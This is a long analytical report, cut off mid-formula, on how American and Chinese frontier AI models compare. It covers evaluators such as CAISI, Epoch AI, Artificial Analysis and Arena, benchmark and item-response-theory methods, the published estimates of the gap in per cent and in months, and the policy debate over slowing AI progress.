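# Can American and Chinese scientists agree on how their countries' best AI models compare?

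## What is being compared, who does the comparing, and what would count as agreement?

The United States and China produce nearly all of the world's most capable general-purpose AI models, the systems that answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. Government bodies, companies and research groups in several countries test these models on the same tasks and publish estimates of the gap between the two countries. Most put the American models ahead, but the estimates range from about three per cent to more than eight months. People cite these estimates in arguments about export controls, regulation and whether American companies have enough of a lead to slow down.

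### The models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. Training a model produces a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Developers of closed models keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, usually through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests and receive replies. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for download. The strongest American models are closed, while the Chinese models that have drawn most attention abroad are open-weight. An American laboratory can therefore run a leading Chinese model on its own machines, but a Chinese laboratory needs the developer to give it access to the strongest American models. Outsiders rarely see models that companies in either country have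 trained but not released.

Four Chinese releases in eighteen months reopened the question of how far behind China is:

- January 2025: DeepSeek released R1. As ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) recounted, the model upset stock markets around the world, because it cost less than similar American models and could compete with them.
- April 2026: DeepSeek previewed V4, with improvements in knowledge, reasoning and the ability to carry out tasks of many steps.
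- June 2026: Z.ai, a Beijing company founded by researchers from Tsinghua University, released GLM-5.2. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* described praise from prominent people in Silicon Valley and a fresh dispute over how quickly China was catching up.
- July 2026: Moonshot AI, also in Beijing, released Kimi K3. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) gave its size as 2.8 trillion parameters, among the largest of any open-weight model.

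Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), published the day after Kimi K3 appeared, relied on rankings by a single evaluator, Arena. ABC News reported that, two months later, newer American models had pushed Kimi K3 well down the rankings of a different evaluator, Artificial Analysis. Both stories may have been right when they ran, since a comparison of frontier models holds only for the date it was made.

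### From prompt to score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) introduces a draft guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American measurement agency. It divides the work into three stages: deciding what to measure and choosing benchmarks for it, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. Even running the tests involves many choices.

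The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, is the US government's AI evaluation body. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the testing method in enough detail to follow. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran them on its own cloud servers. It used a compressed version, which stores each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16, because Z.ai itself seems to serve that version to users. It accessed the American models through APIs. For GLM-5.2, it used Z.ai's recommended settings, including the temperature (how much randomness goes into the choice of each word) and the maximum amount of reasoning before an answer.

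The prompt, which is the text the model receives, also affects scores. For mathematics, CAISI combined each problem with instructions from a Z.ai template to give an explanation, an exact answer and a level of confidence. GLM-5.2's scores on the same problems were 5–10% lower without the template. Elicitation is the evaluators' term for the settings, prompts, tools and computing budget they use to get a model's best performance.

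Scoring depends on the task. OTIS-AIME 2025, one of the mathematics benchmarks, has 30 problems, each worth 3.3 percentage points. The answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a computer can check them by simple comparison. Short answers in chemistry are harder to mark because a correct answer can be worded in many ways, and CAISI had another AI model grade those. In SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real faults in published software, the model has to repair the fault, and the score depends on whether the repaired program passes its tests.

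Tasks like the software repairs also need a scaffold, a program that lets the model run commands, read the results and try again. They also need a limit on how long the model can keep trying. When CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4, it set a budget of 500,000 tokens (fragments of text, weighted by type) for SWE-Bench Verified and a million for two harder benchmarks. CAISI acknowledges that its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', and thinks differences in prompt, scaffold and budget are the likely reason.

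Testing one model on one benchmark gives a percentage of tasks solved, with a margin of error. To combine many benchmarks, some evaluators use item response theory (IRT), a statistical method from school examinations that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, based on which tasks each model solved. In CAISI's version, a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into one between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it.

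Evaluators can express the distance between the two countries' best models as a score gap or a lag. The score gap is the difference between the models' results on the same scale at the same date. The lag is how long ago the leading country first had a model as good as the other country's best today.

### The measurers

CAISI's work on Chinese models has an explicitly national purpose. The US government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) directs CAISI to study Chinese frontier models for censorship and for agreement with Communist Party talking points, and to publish evaluations "as appropriate". It separately directs CAISI to lead work with national security agencies that includes assessing the capabilities of American and "adversary" systems and the state of international competition. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek models in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick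 said in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* that "American AI dominates". The same announcement described CAISI as part of NIST's efforts to secure American leadership in AI.

A Chinese scientist would be right to notice this, but it doesn't mean the numbers are wrong. For DeepSeek V4, CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, weighted five subject areas equally and published its main settings. It has also built up a series of evaluations, testing Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 the following summer. A sceptic could still object that some of its tests are private, so outsiders have to take those scores on trust.

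It is unclear whether the series will continue. The administration has renamed the body the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though its tests of DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi models carry the older name. In October 2026, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of its senior officials would move to the White House. A month later, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* found that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says an order to stop publishing model assessments came in June, which seems to conflict with the July dates on the reports about GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Not all of the centre's work has stopped, since NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on a new draft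 from the centre in late November.

CAISI's counterpart in the British government, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is much better funded. AP puts CAISI's budget of $10 million a year at about an eighth of UK AISI's, while Transformer gives a ratio of almost six to one. The two bodies sometimes work together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether the model could exploit flaws in browser software and carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The assessment covers one dangerous skill, and a country's lead in that skill may differ from its lead in general ability.

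Three private organisations supply most of the other figures in the American debate. Epoch AI, a research group, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which places models on a single scale using scores from 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* sets out the method, which links the benchmarks through models tested on more than one of them. Because the index combines existing scores, it costs little to produce and covers around 200 models, but Epoch AI concedes that a single number oversimplifies capability.

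According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company Artificial Analysis combines nine evaluations of knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge into its Intelligence Index. It also sells AI laboratories and other businesses subscriptions starting at $3,000 a quarter, so some of the firms it ranks may be its customers. Arena, a company that grew out of a university project in Berkeley, ranks models by visitors' votes. Visitors to its website enter a request and choose the better of two answers from unnamed models. The ranking reflects which answers people prefer, and they sometimes prefer a wrong one.

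The Chinese ranking that foreigners cite most is SuperCLUE. The group behind it started with tests of Chinese-language understanding and now regularly ranks Chinese and foreign models together. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, runs OpenCompass, a testing platform with open code and public leaderboards. The laboratory also trains its own models. FlagEval belongs to the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, another state-backed institute. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, tests models and helps write technical standards for the industry.

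All of these bodies are based in the United States, China, or a US ally, and several are accountable to a government or do business with the companies they rank.

### Why the number matters

For most of the past few years, the size of the lead mattered for prestige and trade policy. It gained a more definite use in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies should slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. His plan has three steps: companies give outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments try to reach an arrangement with authoritarian ones.

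The size of the lead matters at the step where the democracies act together. Amodei reasons that they can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, because beyond that point Chinese projects that have not slowed would overtake them. An eight-month slowdown planned around an eight-month lead would put China in front if the true lead were three months. Amodei also hopes to gain "an extra year or two" for safety research, which is longer than the lead in most published estimates. On this reasoning, the democracies' lead would allow only part of that delay, and the rest would require either China to slow down too or a wider lead.

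Zilan Qian, a researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI, replied that nobody says how large a lead would be enough. On a visit to Washington, Qian heard several people say that the United States should get further ahead so that it would be more comfortable slowing down. When asked how far ahead was enough, none of them had a clear answer, and the proposed policies implied that a larger lead is always better. If that is the view, no measurement can ever trigger a slowdown, and "get ahead first" becomes a permanent argument against regulation. This seems right, though a better estimate of the gap would still help someone who has a threshold in mind. President Trump appears closer to the view that any lead is too small. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, cites his opposition to calls for a slowdown and his remark that "whoever wins AI wins".

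Other critics doubt that the American lead should be measured in months. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the real American advantage is having about nine times as much computing power for AI, which a few months of delay would not remove. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* questions the assumption that China would carry on at the same speed. Chinese companies learn a good deal from following closely behind American ones, so if American companies delayed their releases by six months, Chinese companies would lose up to six months of newer models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. If that is correct, Amodei's budget is larger than the lag suggests. But his argument and most replies to it still start from an estimate of the lag.

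### Four kinds of agreement

Two scientists who disagree about "the gap" may be disagreeing about any of four things.

| What they could agree on | The question they would have to settle |
|---|---|
| The models | Which models represent each country, at what date, and do unreleased ones count? |
| The procedure | Which tasks, in which language, with what prompts, tools and budgets, and how do the scores combine? |
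| The result | Do two teams that separately follow the same procedure on the same models get the same figures, within the margin of error? |
| The meaning | Does the result show that one country is months ahead, that the other has caught up, or that a slowdown is safe? |

People who disagree about how models compare often disagree about how to test them. Z.ai, a Chinese company, described GLM-5.2's coding ability as roughly between that of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI, an American government body, placed it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, CAISI's own private benchmark, in which models rewrite programs in another programming language. But when CAISI reran two public benchmarks, in science and mathematics, it reproduced the scores Z.ai had published. The two organizations differed over which tests should represent coding ability, and whether those should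 include a private one built by an American agency.

CAISI reran those benchmarks to check its own equipment, not to reach an understanding with anyone. Still, the rerun suggests that agreement on results may be the easiest of the four to get, once the models and the procedure are fixed. Fixing the procedure means deciding what the test is for. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, notes that the NIST draft has evaluators begin by writing down what they want to measure and how they will use the result. An American official and a Chinese developer could easily write down different things.

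Evaluators already treat interpreting results as separate from measuring performance. NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, leaves interpretation out of its guide to good practice in automated testing. Rivals can therefore share a method, and even a set of scores, but draw opposite conclusions. This also happens within one country. Qian points out that China has consistently trailed on the main capability measures, yet many people in Washington believe it is winning.

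## How large is the gap according to each measurer?

The measurers tested different models on different dates, and some reported a score gap while others reported a lag.

Some of the figures come directly from the measurers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, compares the two countries in its chapter on technical performance. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the independent analyst scaling01 (2026), measures one Chinese model on two indexes. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives Epoch AI's latest figure for cyber security.

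The press reported other figures. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* and The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* carried estimates by Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* used scores from Artificial Analysis. aicentral's *A week of new models* quoted a technical report in which DeepSeek estimated its own lag.

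| Measurer | Date | Models compared | Unit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023–2025 | Best models of each country over the period | Months, on the ECI | 7 on average, range 4 to 14 |
| Stanford HAI | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 and Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview | Per cent of Arena score | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek, quoted by aicentral | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier | Months | 3 to 6 |
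| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier | Months | About 8 |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, in The Next Web | June 2026 | Top models of each country | Per cent | 6 |
| Artificial Analysis, in Hindustan Times | June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and GLM-5.2 | Per cent; months | About 17; about 4 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and earlier American models | Nearest American equal | GPT-5.2, about six months older |
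| UK AISI and CAISI | July 2026 | Kimi K3 and the best American models in cyber | Average steps completed, out of 32 | 17 against 28.5 |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3 and earlier American models | Months, on two indexes | 1.2 to 1.6 (Artificial Analysis); 4.4 to 5.3 (ECI) |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, in The Straits Times | October 2026 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Anthropic's best | Per cent | 3 |
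| Barry | Late 2026 | GLM-5.3 and the closed-weight frontier | Months, cyber only | 6 to 7 |
| Artificial Analysis, in Tom's Hardware | November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro | Index points | 65 against 47 |

Every row has an American model ahead.

### Where the 3% comes from

Stanford HAI took its figure from Arena's ranking, which is based on visitors' votes. In March 2026 the top American model had 1,503 points and the top Chinese model had 1,464, a difference of 39 points, or 2.7% of the Chinese model's score. Stanford HAI concluded from this that the gap between the two countries had "effectively closed".

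It also wrote that American and Chinese models had traded places at the top of performance rankings several times since early 2025. Its figures don't show this. The only occasion it describes is February 2025, when it says in one passage that DeepSeek-R1 briefly matched the top American model and in another that R1 surpassed it. But the scores it gives for that month are 1,400 for R1 and 1,405 for OpenAI's o1. The lead may have changed on some other day, but an American model is ahead in both comparisons for which it gives numbers.

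Bloomberg Intelligence measures the gap using LiveBench, a public benchmark of questions, puzzles and tasks. The Next Web reported that the gap had averaged 10–15% over the previous twelve months, then fell to 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June. By October, Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 3%, based on scores of 81.1 for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and 83.4 for Anthropic's best model. Even with a gap that small, V4.1 Flash ranked sixth, with five models in the 2.3 points above it. The Straits Times noted that only three of the top 15 models were Chinese.

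Four days after the Bloomberg report, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) repeated the 3% figure and described it as the lowest gap on record. The newspaper credited Bloomberg Intelligence but left out LiveBench and the sixth place. It also cited Stanford's 2.7% in support. Both percentages come from American institutions, though a reader could easily mistake them for Chinese estimates.

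### Estimates in months

Epoch AI's estimates are less favorable to China. It found that every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months and never by less than four. The data behind this average end in December 2025, before the Chinese releases that caused excitement in 2026.

The scores also have wide margins of error. Epoch AI put Alibaba's Qwen3-Max at 145.3, with an interval from 139.8 to 153.2. The low end would make it weaker than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and the high end would make it nearly as good as Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released nine months later. Most models have narrower intervals, but they are probably still too wide to give the gap as a precise number of months.

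A more recent Epoch AI comparison found that the best open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months in the first months of 2026. This is a rough guide to the gap between China and the United States, because Chinese companies make most of the strongest open-weight models. It leaves out any closed Chinese model that is better than the open ones.

The gap has changed the most on Artificial Analysis's index. In June, Claude Fable 5 scored about 17% higher than GLM-5.2, and Hindustan Times reported that a comparable Western model had come out about four months before GLM-5.2. In July, Kimi K3 scored 57 and ranked third, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Counterpoint Research (2026). By late November, the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47 points and Claude Fable 5.2 had 65, with models from OpenAI, Google and Meta in between.

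Artificial Analysis scores from different months can't be subtracted from one another, because the scale has changed. Chinese models did not get worse between July and November. Artificial Analysis changed its method in the weeks before the November scores, as Tom's Hardware acknowledged, and Chinese models did less well on some of the tests it added. The scale seems to have shifted earlier in the year too, since GPT-5.5 scored 60 in April but ranked below Kimi K3, which scored 57, in July. The change in rank is better evidence, and the best Chinese model did fall in rank in the autumn.

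Epoch AI's latest estimate of a six-to-seven-month gap covers only cyber security. Barry found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index, matched the best closed-weight score from six to seven months earlier. Tom's Hardware also wrongly described this as a gap in intelligence.

scaling01's estimates of Kimi K3's lag, made within days of its release, show most clearly that the choice of index matters. The lag was 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis index and 4.4 to 5.3 months on the ECI, based on a preliminary ECI score that scaling01 calculated from the first available results. scaling01 prefers the ECI for general ability because agent tasks and short coding problems make up more than half the weight of the Artificial Analysis index, and sees the latter as a measure of everyday usefulness. That seems a fair description, though someone choosing a model for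 work might reasonably care more about usefulness.

The lowest estimate also followed Kimi K3. Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute in Washington, published a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", which rejected the conventional lag of six to eight months. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the new gap at a couple of weeks. That estimate is hard to reconcile with any of the broad measures except, at a stretch, that month's Artificial Analysis ranking.

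### The three government evaluations

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks: one in cyber security, two in software engineering, two in natural sciences, one in abstract reasoning and three in mathematics. Two were held-out tests, whose tasks the testers keep from developers and the public. These were PortBench, CAISI's private software benchmark, and the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, the abstract reasoning test. A few outside parties may have seen the semi-private tasks. To check its set-up, CAISI first reproduced DeepSeek's own result on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

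To place V4 on a timeline, CAISI used item response theory to combine these results with older ones, covering 16 benchmarks and 35 models in all. V4 scored 800 points, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each give or take about 28. On CAISI's scale, every additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's odds on a given task were roughly 14 times V4's. CAISI judged that V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. Among the models tested in the same round, V4 was closest to GPT-5.4 mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model.

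For GLM-5.2, which came out on 16 June, CAISI named the most similar American models instead of giving a lag in months. GLM-5.2 was similar overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, and similar in cyber security to Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The release dates imply a lag of about six months overall and about four months in cyber security.

The gap may have shrunk from eight months to six between April and June, but CAISI's two evaluations can't establish that it did. CAISI changed the tests between them. The overall scale for GLM-5.2 used 15 benchmarks and left out ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 had scored 46%, 33 points behind GPT-5.5. Dropping that benchmark probably helped the Chinese side. GLM-5.2 and V4 also scored within about two points of each other on seven of the eight tests that CAISI listed for both. GLM-5.2 was clearly better only in cyber,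 with 39% against 32%.

The joint assessment of Kimi K3 by UK AISI and CAISI was much smaller. It covered only a selection of cyber tests because of how Moonshot was hosting the model before it published the weights. On ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 did not reach the benchmark's highest level on any task, while the best American models reached it on an average of 20.

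The other main test, the 32-step network attack, would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 did finish all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts, compared with six or seven out of ten for the strongest American models.

UK AISI and CAISI called these results preliminary. Their overall cyber score for Kimi K3 relied on ExploitBench alone, so it has a wider margin of error than the other models' scores. The joint assessment put GLM-5.2 at 24% on ExploitBench, while CAISI's own report two weeks earlier put it at 21.4%, give or take 0.9. Neither document explains the difference, which is larger than the stated margin of error but much too small to change the conclusion that the best American models were well ahead.

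### How the gap varies by domain

The table uses CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 to compare the domains directly. On each benchmark, it compares GLM-5.2 with whichever of two publicly released American models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, did better.

| Domain | Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Better of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 97.8 | 98.7 | 0.9 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 98.6 | 100.0 | 1.4 |
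| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 95.5 | 97.3 | 1.8 |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 91.4 | 95.5 | 4.1 |
| Science | FrontierScience | 74.5 | 79.5 | 5.0 |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 75.3 | 87.1 | 11.8 |
| Cyber | ExploitBench | 21.4 | 40.7 | 19.3 |
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 39.3 | 70.5 | 31.2 |
| Software | PortBench (unpublished) | 41.7 | 78.0 | 36.3 |

Including Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 57.2 on ExploitBench and 80.1 on PortBench, would widen the gap further. Anthropic had given the model to only about forty vetted partners when it announced it in April. CAISI ran the American models without some of the safeguards in their public versions, so that refusals would not lower their scores.

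The three mathematics tests use problems from competitions for school students. GLM-5.2 beat Opus 4.8 on two of them, though by margins that could be due to chance. The best models score so close to the maximum on these tests that the tests can no longer separate them, so the results don't show that China has caught up in mathematics. The gap is large on harder problems. Kimi K3, a stronger model than GLM-5.2 on most measures, solved about 39% of Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level problems. Some models from OpenAI and Anthropic came close to 90%, as The Decoder reported from Epoch AI's data.

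So the differences between domains are partly differences between easy and hard tests, but that can't be the whole explanation. SWE-Bench Verified and PortBench both test software engineering. The American models scored 87% on the first and 78% on the second, while GLM-5.2 dropped from 75% to 42%. One possible reason is that PortBench is unpublished, so developers can't have trained on it. Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found a similar pattern across many models before GLM-5.2 came out. He estimated that Chinese models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones, according to Hindustan Times. PortBench may also involve a different kind of work from the fault-fixing in SWE-Bench Verified.

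Cyber security has one of the largest score gaps in the table, but CAISI's nearest-equal comparison gave it a shorter lag than general ability, about four months against six. These results are compatible, because if American models improved very fast in cyber during the spring of 2026, a Chinese model only four months behind could score much lower. The score is more useful for judging what a Chinese model can do today, while the lag is more useful for estimating how long a particular American cyber capability stays exclusive.

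Chinese models have also led in some narrower skills. In July Kimi K3 became the first Chinese model to top Arena's ranking for front-end coding, the building of web pages, with 1,679 points against 1,631 for Claude Fable 5. GLM-5.2 had topped LiveBench's ranking for agentic coding, where the model carries out a programming job in many steps. scaling01 put Kimi K3 level with Fable 5 at writing the low-level programs that make AI chips run efficiently. These results are all in coding, so PortBench doesn't represent that whole field either.

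### What Chinese developers and scientists say

DeepSeek wrote in its technical report that V4 Pro "falls marginally short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro", and described a trajectory three to six months behind the frontier. Its own test results were more favorable. CAISI observed that on those tests V4 looked about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. DeepSeek almost certainly did not take GPT-5.5 into account, because OpenAI had released it only the day before the report came out. With GPT-5.5 included, the upper end of DeepSeek's range would be a couple of months below CAISI's figure, or possibly closer.

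Moonshot published results for Kimi K3 on 35 benchmarks and called the model "open frontier intelligence". By scaling01's count, Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot chose the benchmarks itself, and they include none in cyber security and hardly any difficult mathematics. The selection suited Kimi K3, but Moonshot's figures still had Fable 5 ahead on most of the benchmarks.

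The heads of Chinese laboratories have been more optimistic about the future than about the present. According to Hindustan Times, Chinese developers were pessimistic early in 2026 about outclassing American models before 2030. After GLM-5.2 appeared in June, Elon Musk predicted that China would match the existing frontier by early 2027. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai and a professor at Tsinghua University, replied that it "won't take that long", which implies that Chinese models had not yet matched the frontier. In October Tang said that China still had to catch up in high-end chips, the basic architecture of AI systems and the wider technology ecosystem.

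Zhang Yaqin, the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, told China Daily that China was two to three years behind in large models before DeepSeek's breakthrough, and that the gap had since narrowed to two or three months. Zhang's estimate of the present gap is shorter than Epoch AI's, but the estimate of the past gap is much longer, since Epoch AI never found a lag of more than 14 months after the start of 2023. How dramatic the catch-up looks depends as much on the past estimate as on the present one. Zhang was speaking from general knowledge of the field and named no test, so both estimates are a senior Chinese scientist's opinion and can't be checked like measurements.

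In an interview that China Daily quoted, Yu Xiaohui, a former president of the government institute CAICT, called Chinese models broadly comparable with the leading foreign ones in basic capabilities, and sometimes better at tasks in Chinese, but weaker in demanding reasoning and in using tools. CAISI's results fit this description quite well. The models were nearly level on school mathematics and science questions, but far apart on abstract reasoning and long software tasks.

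### Order, size and direction

Leaving aside SuperCLUE, which tests models in Chinese, no broad measure above puts a Chinese model first. Kimi K3 came closest, placing third on the Artificial Analysis index. Axios reported that it ranked above Opus 4.8 in Arena's general text ranking on Kimi K3's release, but MUFG's *The Evolution of Global AI LM Rankings* (2026) shows that the top five in that ranking were all American a week later. Three of those five were versions of Opus 4.6 and 4.7, which are older than Opus 4.8. Semafor's *China closes the gap in AI race with US* (2026) cites an August Bloomberg analysis that found the American lead narrowing, with the top American systems still ahead on benchmarks.

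Chinese developers and scientists largely accept this order. DeepSeek wrote that it was behind, Moonshot's own results showed Fable 5 ahead, and Zhang and Yu described a remaining gap. American and Chinese scientists could probably agree today that the best public American model is better overall than the best public Chinese one, and that the gap is smallest on well-known exam-style tests.

American and Chinese scientists would find it harder to agree on whether the gap is growing. In May, CAISI's chart showed the gap widening while the Artificial Analysis index showed it staying fairly constant, as The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* pointed out. Bloomberg Intelligence had the gap shrinking to a fifth of its size within the year. When scaling01 extended the trends on two indexes, Chinese models overtook American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never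 on the ECI. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, also took the ECI as evidence that China was nowhere near catching up in general capability.

Much of this disagreement probably comes from the timing of releases. Kimi K3 came out five weeks after Fable 5, before Anthropic had released a newer model, and the gap looked small. It looked large in Artificial Analysis's November scores, which came soon after the release of Fable 5.2. Two snapshots a few months apart can show the gap growing or shrinking, depending on who released a model last. A longer series such as Epoch AI's is a better guide to the trend, and its average gap of four months for open-weight models in early 2026 is at the low end of its earlier range for China. That is consistent with some narrowing, but the two figures are for different groups of models.

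Most of the broad estimates put the gap between two and eight months, and they don't divide neatly by country. DeepSeek's estimate of three to six months overlaps with Epoch AI's range. CAISI's eight months is at the long end, and Zhang's two to three is near the short end. But the strongest statements that the gap has gone, "effectively closed" and "caught up", came from two American institutions, Stanford and a Washington think tank.

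## Why can the same evidence give three per cent or eight months?

The scores that CAISI published for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 can produce very different headlines, even if nobody disputes them. On the five science and mathematics benchmarks, GPT-5.5 averaged 94.0% and V4 averaged 90.6%, a gap of 3.4 points. Averaging all nine benchmarks gives a gap of 14 points. CAISI sorts the nine into five subject areas, and if each area counts equally, the gap is 20 points. CAISI's own headline described the gap as eight months.

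All of these figures follow correctly from the scores. They differ because people make different choices about which tests to count, how much weight to give each one, and which unit to report.

### Percentages and odds

On GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test, GPT-5.5 scored 96% and V4 scored 90%. This six-point gap looks larger when measured by mistakes or odds. V4 made two and a half times as many mistakes as GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 answered 24 questions correctly for every one it got wrong, and V4 answered nine, so GPT-5.5's odds of success (the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing) were 2.7 times V4's.

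Six points mean much less in the middle of the scale, where improving from 50% to 56% raises a model's odds only from 1 to about 1.3. So odds are a better guide than percentages when scores are high, but they become unreliable at the very top. On OTIS-AIME 2025, GPT-5.5 scored 100% and V4 scored 97%, a difference of about one problem in 30. The perfect score gives GPT-5.5 infinite odds, but only because the test was too easy for it.

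Evaluators call a benchmark saturated once it can no longer separate the best models. For this reason, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed IFBench, a test of following instructions, from its index in June and GPQA-Diamond in September. An evaluator can also make the whole index harder. VentureBeat reported that Artificial Analysis did this in one overhaul, lowering the top scores from 73 to 50 or below to leave room for later models to improve.

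To see how much saturation can hide, suppose that one model has 14 times the odds of another on every task, which is what CAISI's ratings imply for GPT-5.5 and V4. The gap in percentage points then depends on how hard the tasks are:

| Weaker model's score | Stronger model's score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99.9% | 0.9 |
| 90% | 99.2% | 9.2 |
| 50% | 93.4% | 43.4 |
| 21% | 79.0% | 58.0 |
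| 1% | 12.5% | 11.5 |

The two models are equally far apart in every row. A very hard test hides the difference too, because both models fail most of it.

The 2.7% that Stanford HAI took from Arena's ranking has a different problem: only the difference between two Arena ratings is meaningful, as with chess ratings. A 39-point lead predicts that visitors will prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time, leaving ties aside. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's rating, that prediction would stay the same, but the percentage gap would fall from 2.7% to 1.6%. Bloomberg Intelligence's 3% is easier to defend because LiveBench scores have a real zero. The scores of 83.4 and 81.1 convert to odds of about 5.0 and 4.3 to 1, so the gap on that benchmark was small.

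### One rating from many tests

Item response theory accounts for some tasks being harder than others by estimating each task's difficulty. In CAISI's version, the chance of success is the logistic function of ability θ minus difficulty δ, so the odds of success are e^(θ − δ). Dividing one model's odds on a task by another's cancels the difficulty and leaves e^(θ₁ − θ₂). The better model therefore has the same advantage in odds on every task.

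Every 400 points on CAISI's scale multiplies the odds by ten, so the 460-point gap between GPT-5.5 and V4 multiplies them by 10^(460/400), or about 14.

CAISI's figure of 14 is compatible with the smaller odds ratios on individual benchmarks, because mixing easy and hard tasks in one test makes the ratio calculated from total scores smaller. Apart from the perfect score on OTIS-AIME, the largest difference among the nine benchmarks is in cyber security, where 71% against 32% gives odds about five times as high. If a test is half easy and half hard, a weaker model might solve 95% of the easy tasks and 10% of the hard ones, for a total of 52.5%. A model with 14 times the odds on each task would solve 99.6% and 61%, for a total of 80%. The odds calculated from those two totals differ by less than a factor of four.

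A more serious weakness is the assumption that one model's advantage is the same on every task. V4 matched GPT-5.5 on PUMaC, a mathematics competition, but fell far behind on cyber security. A single rating averages over these differences, so it depends on the mix of tests. CAISI weights each field equally, so mathematics counts for a fifth of the result even though its tests are nearly saturated. Cyber security also counts for a fifth, though CAISI used only one benchmark for it and estimated V4's full score from some of the tasks. Equal weights are a reasonable default, but someone who cares mostly about science would give it more weight and get a smaller gap.

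The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses a form with two numbers per test, and it works with scores on whole benchmarks instead of individual tasks. In symbols, the predicted score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D))

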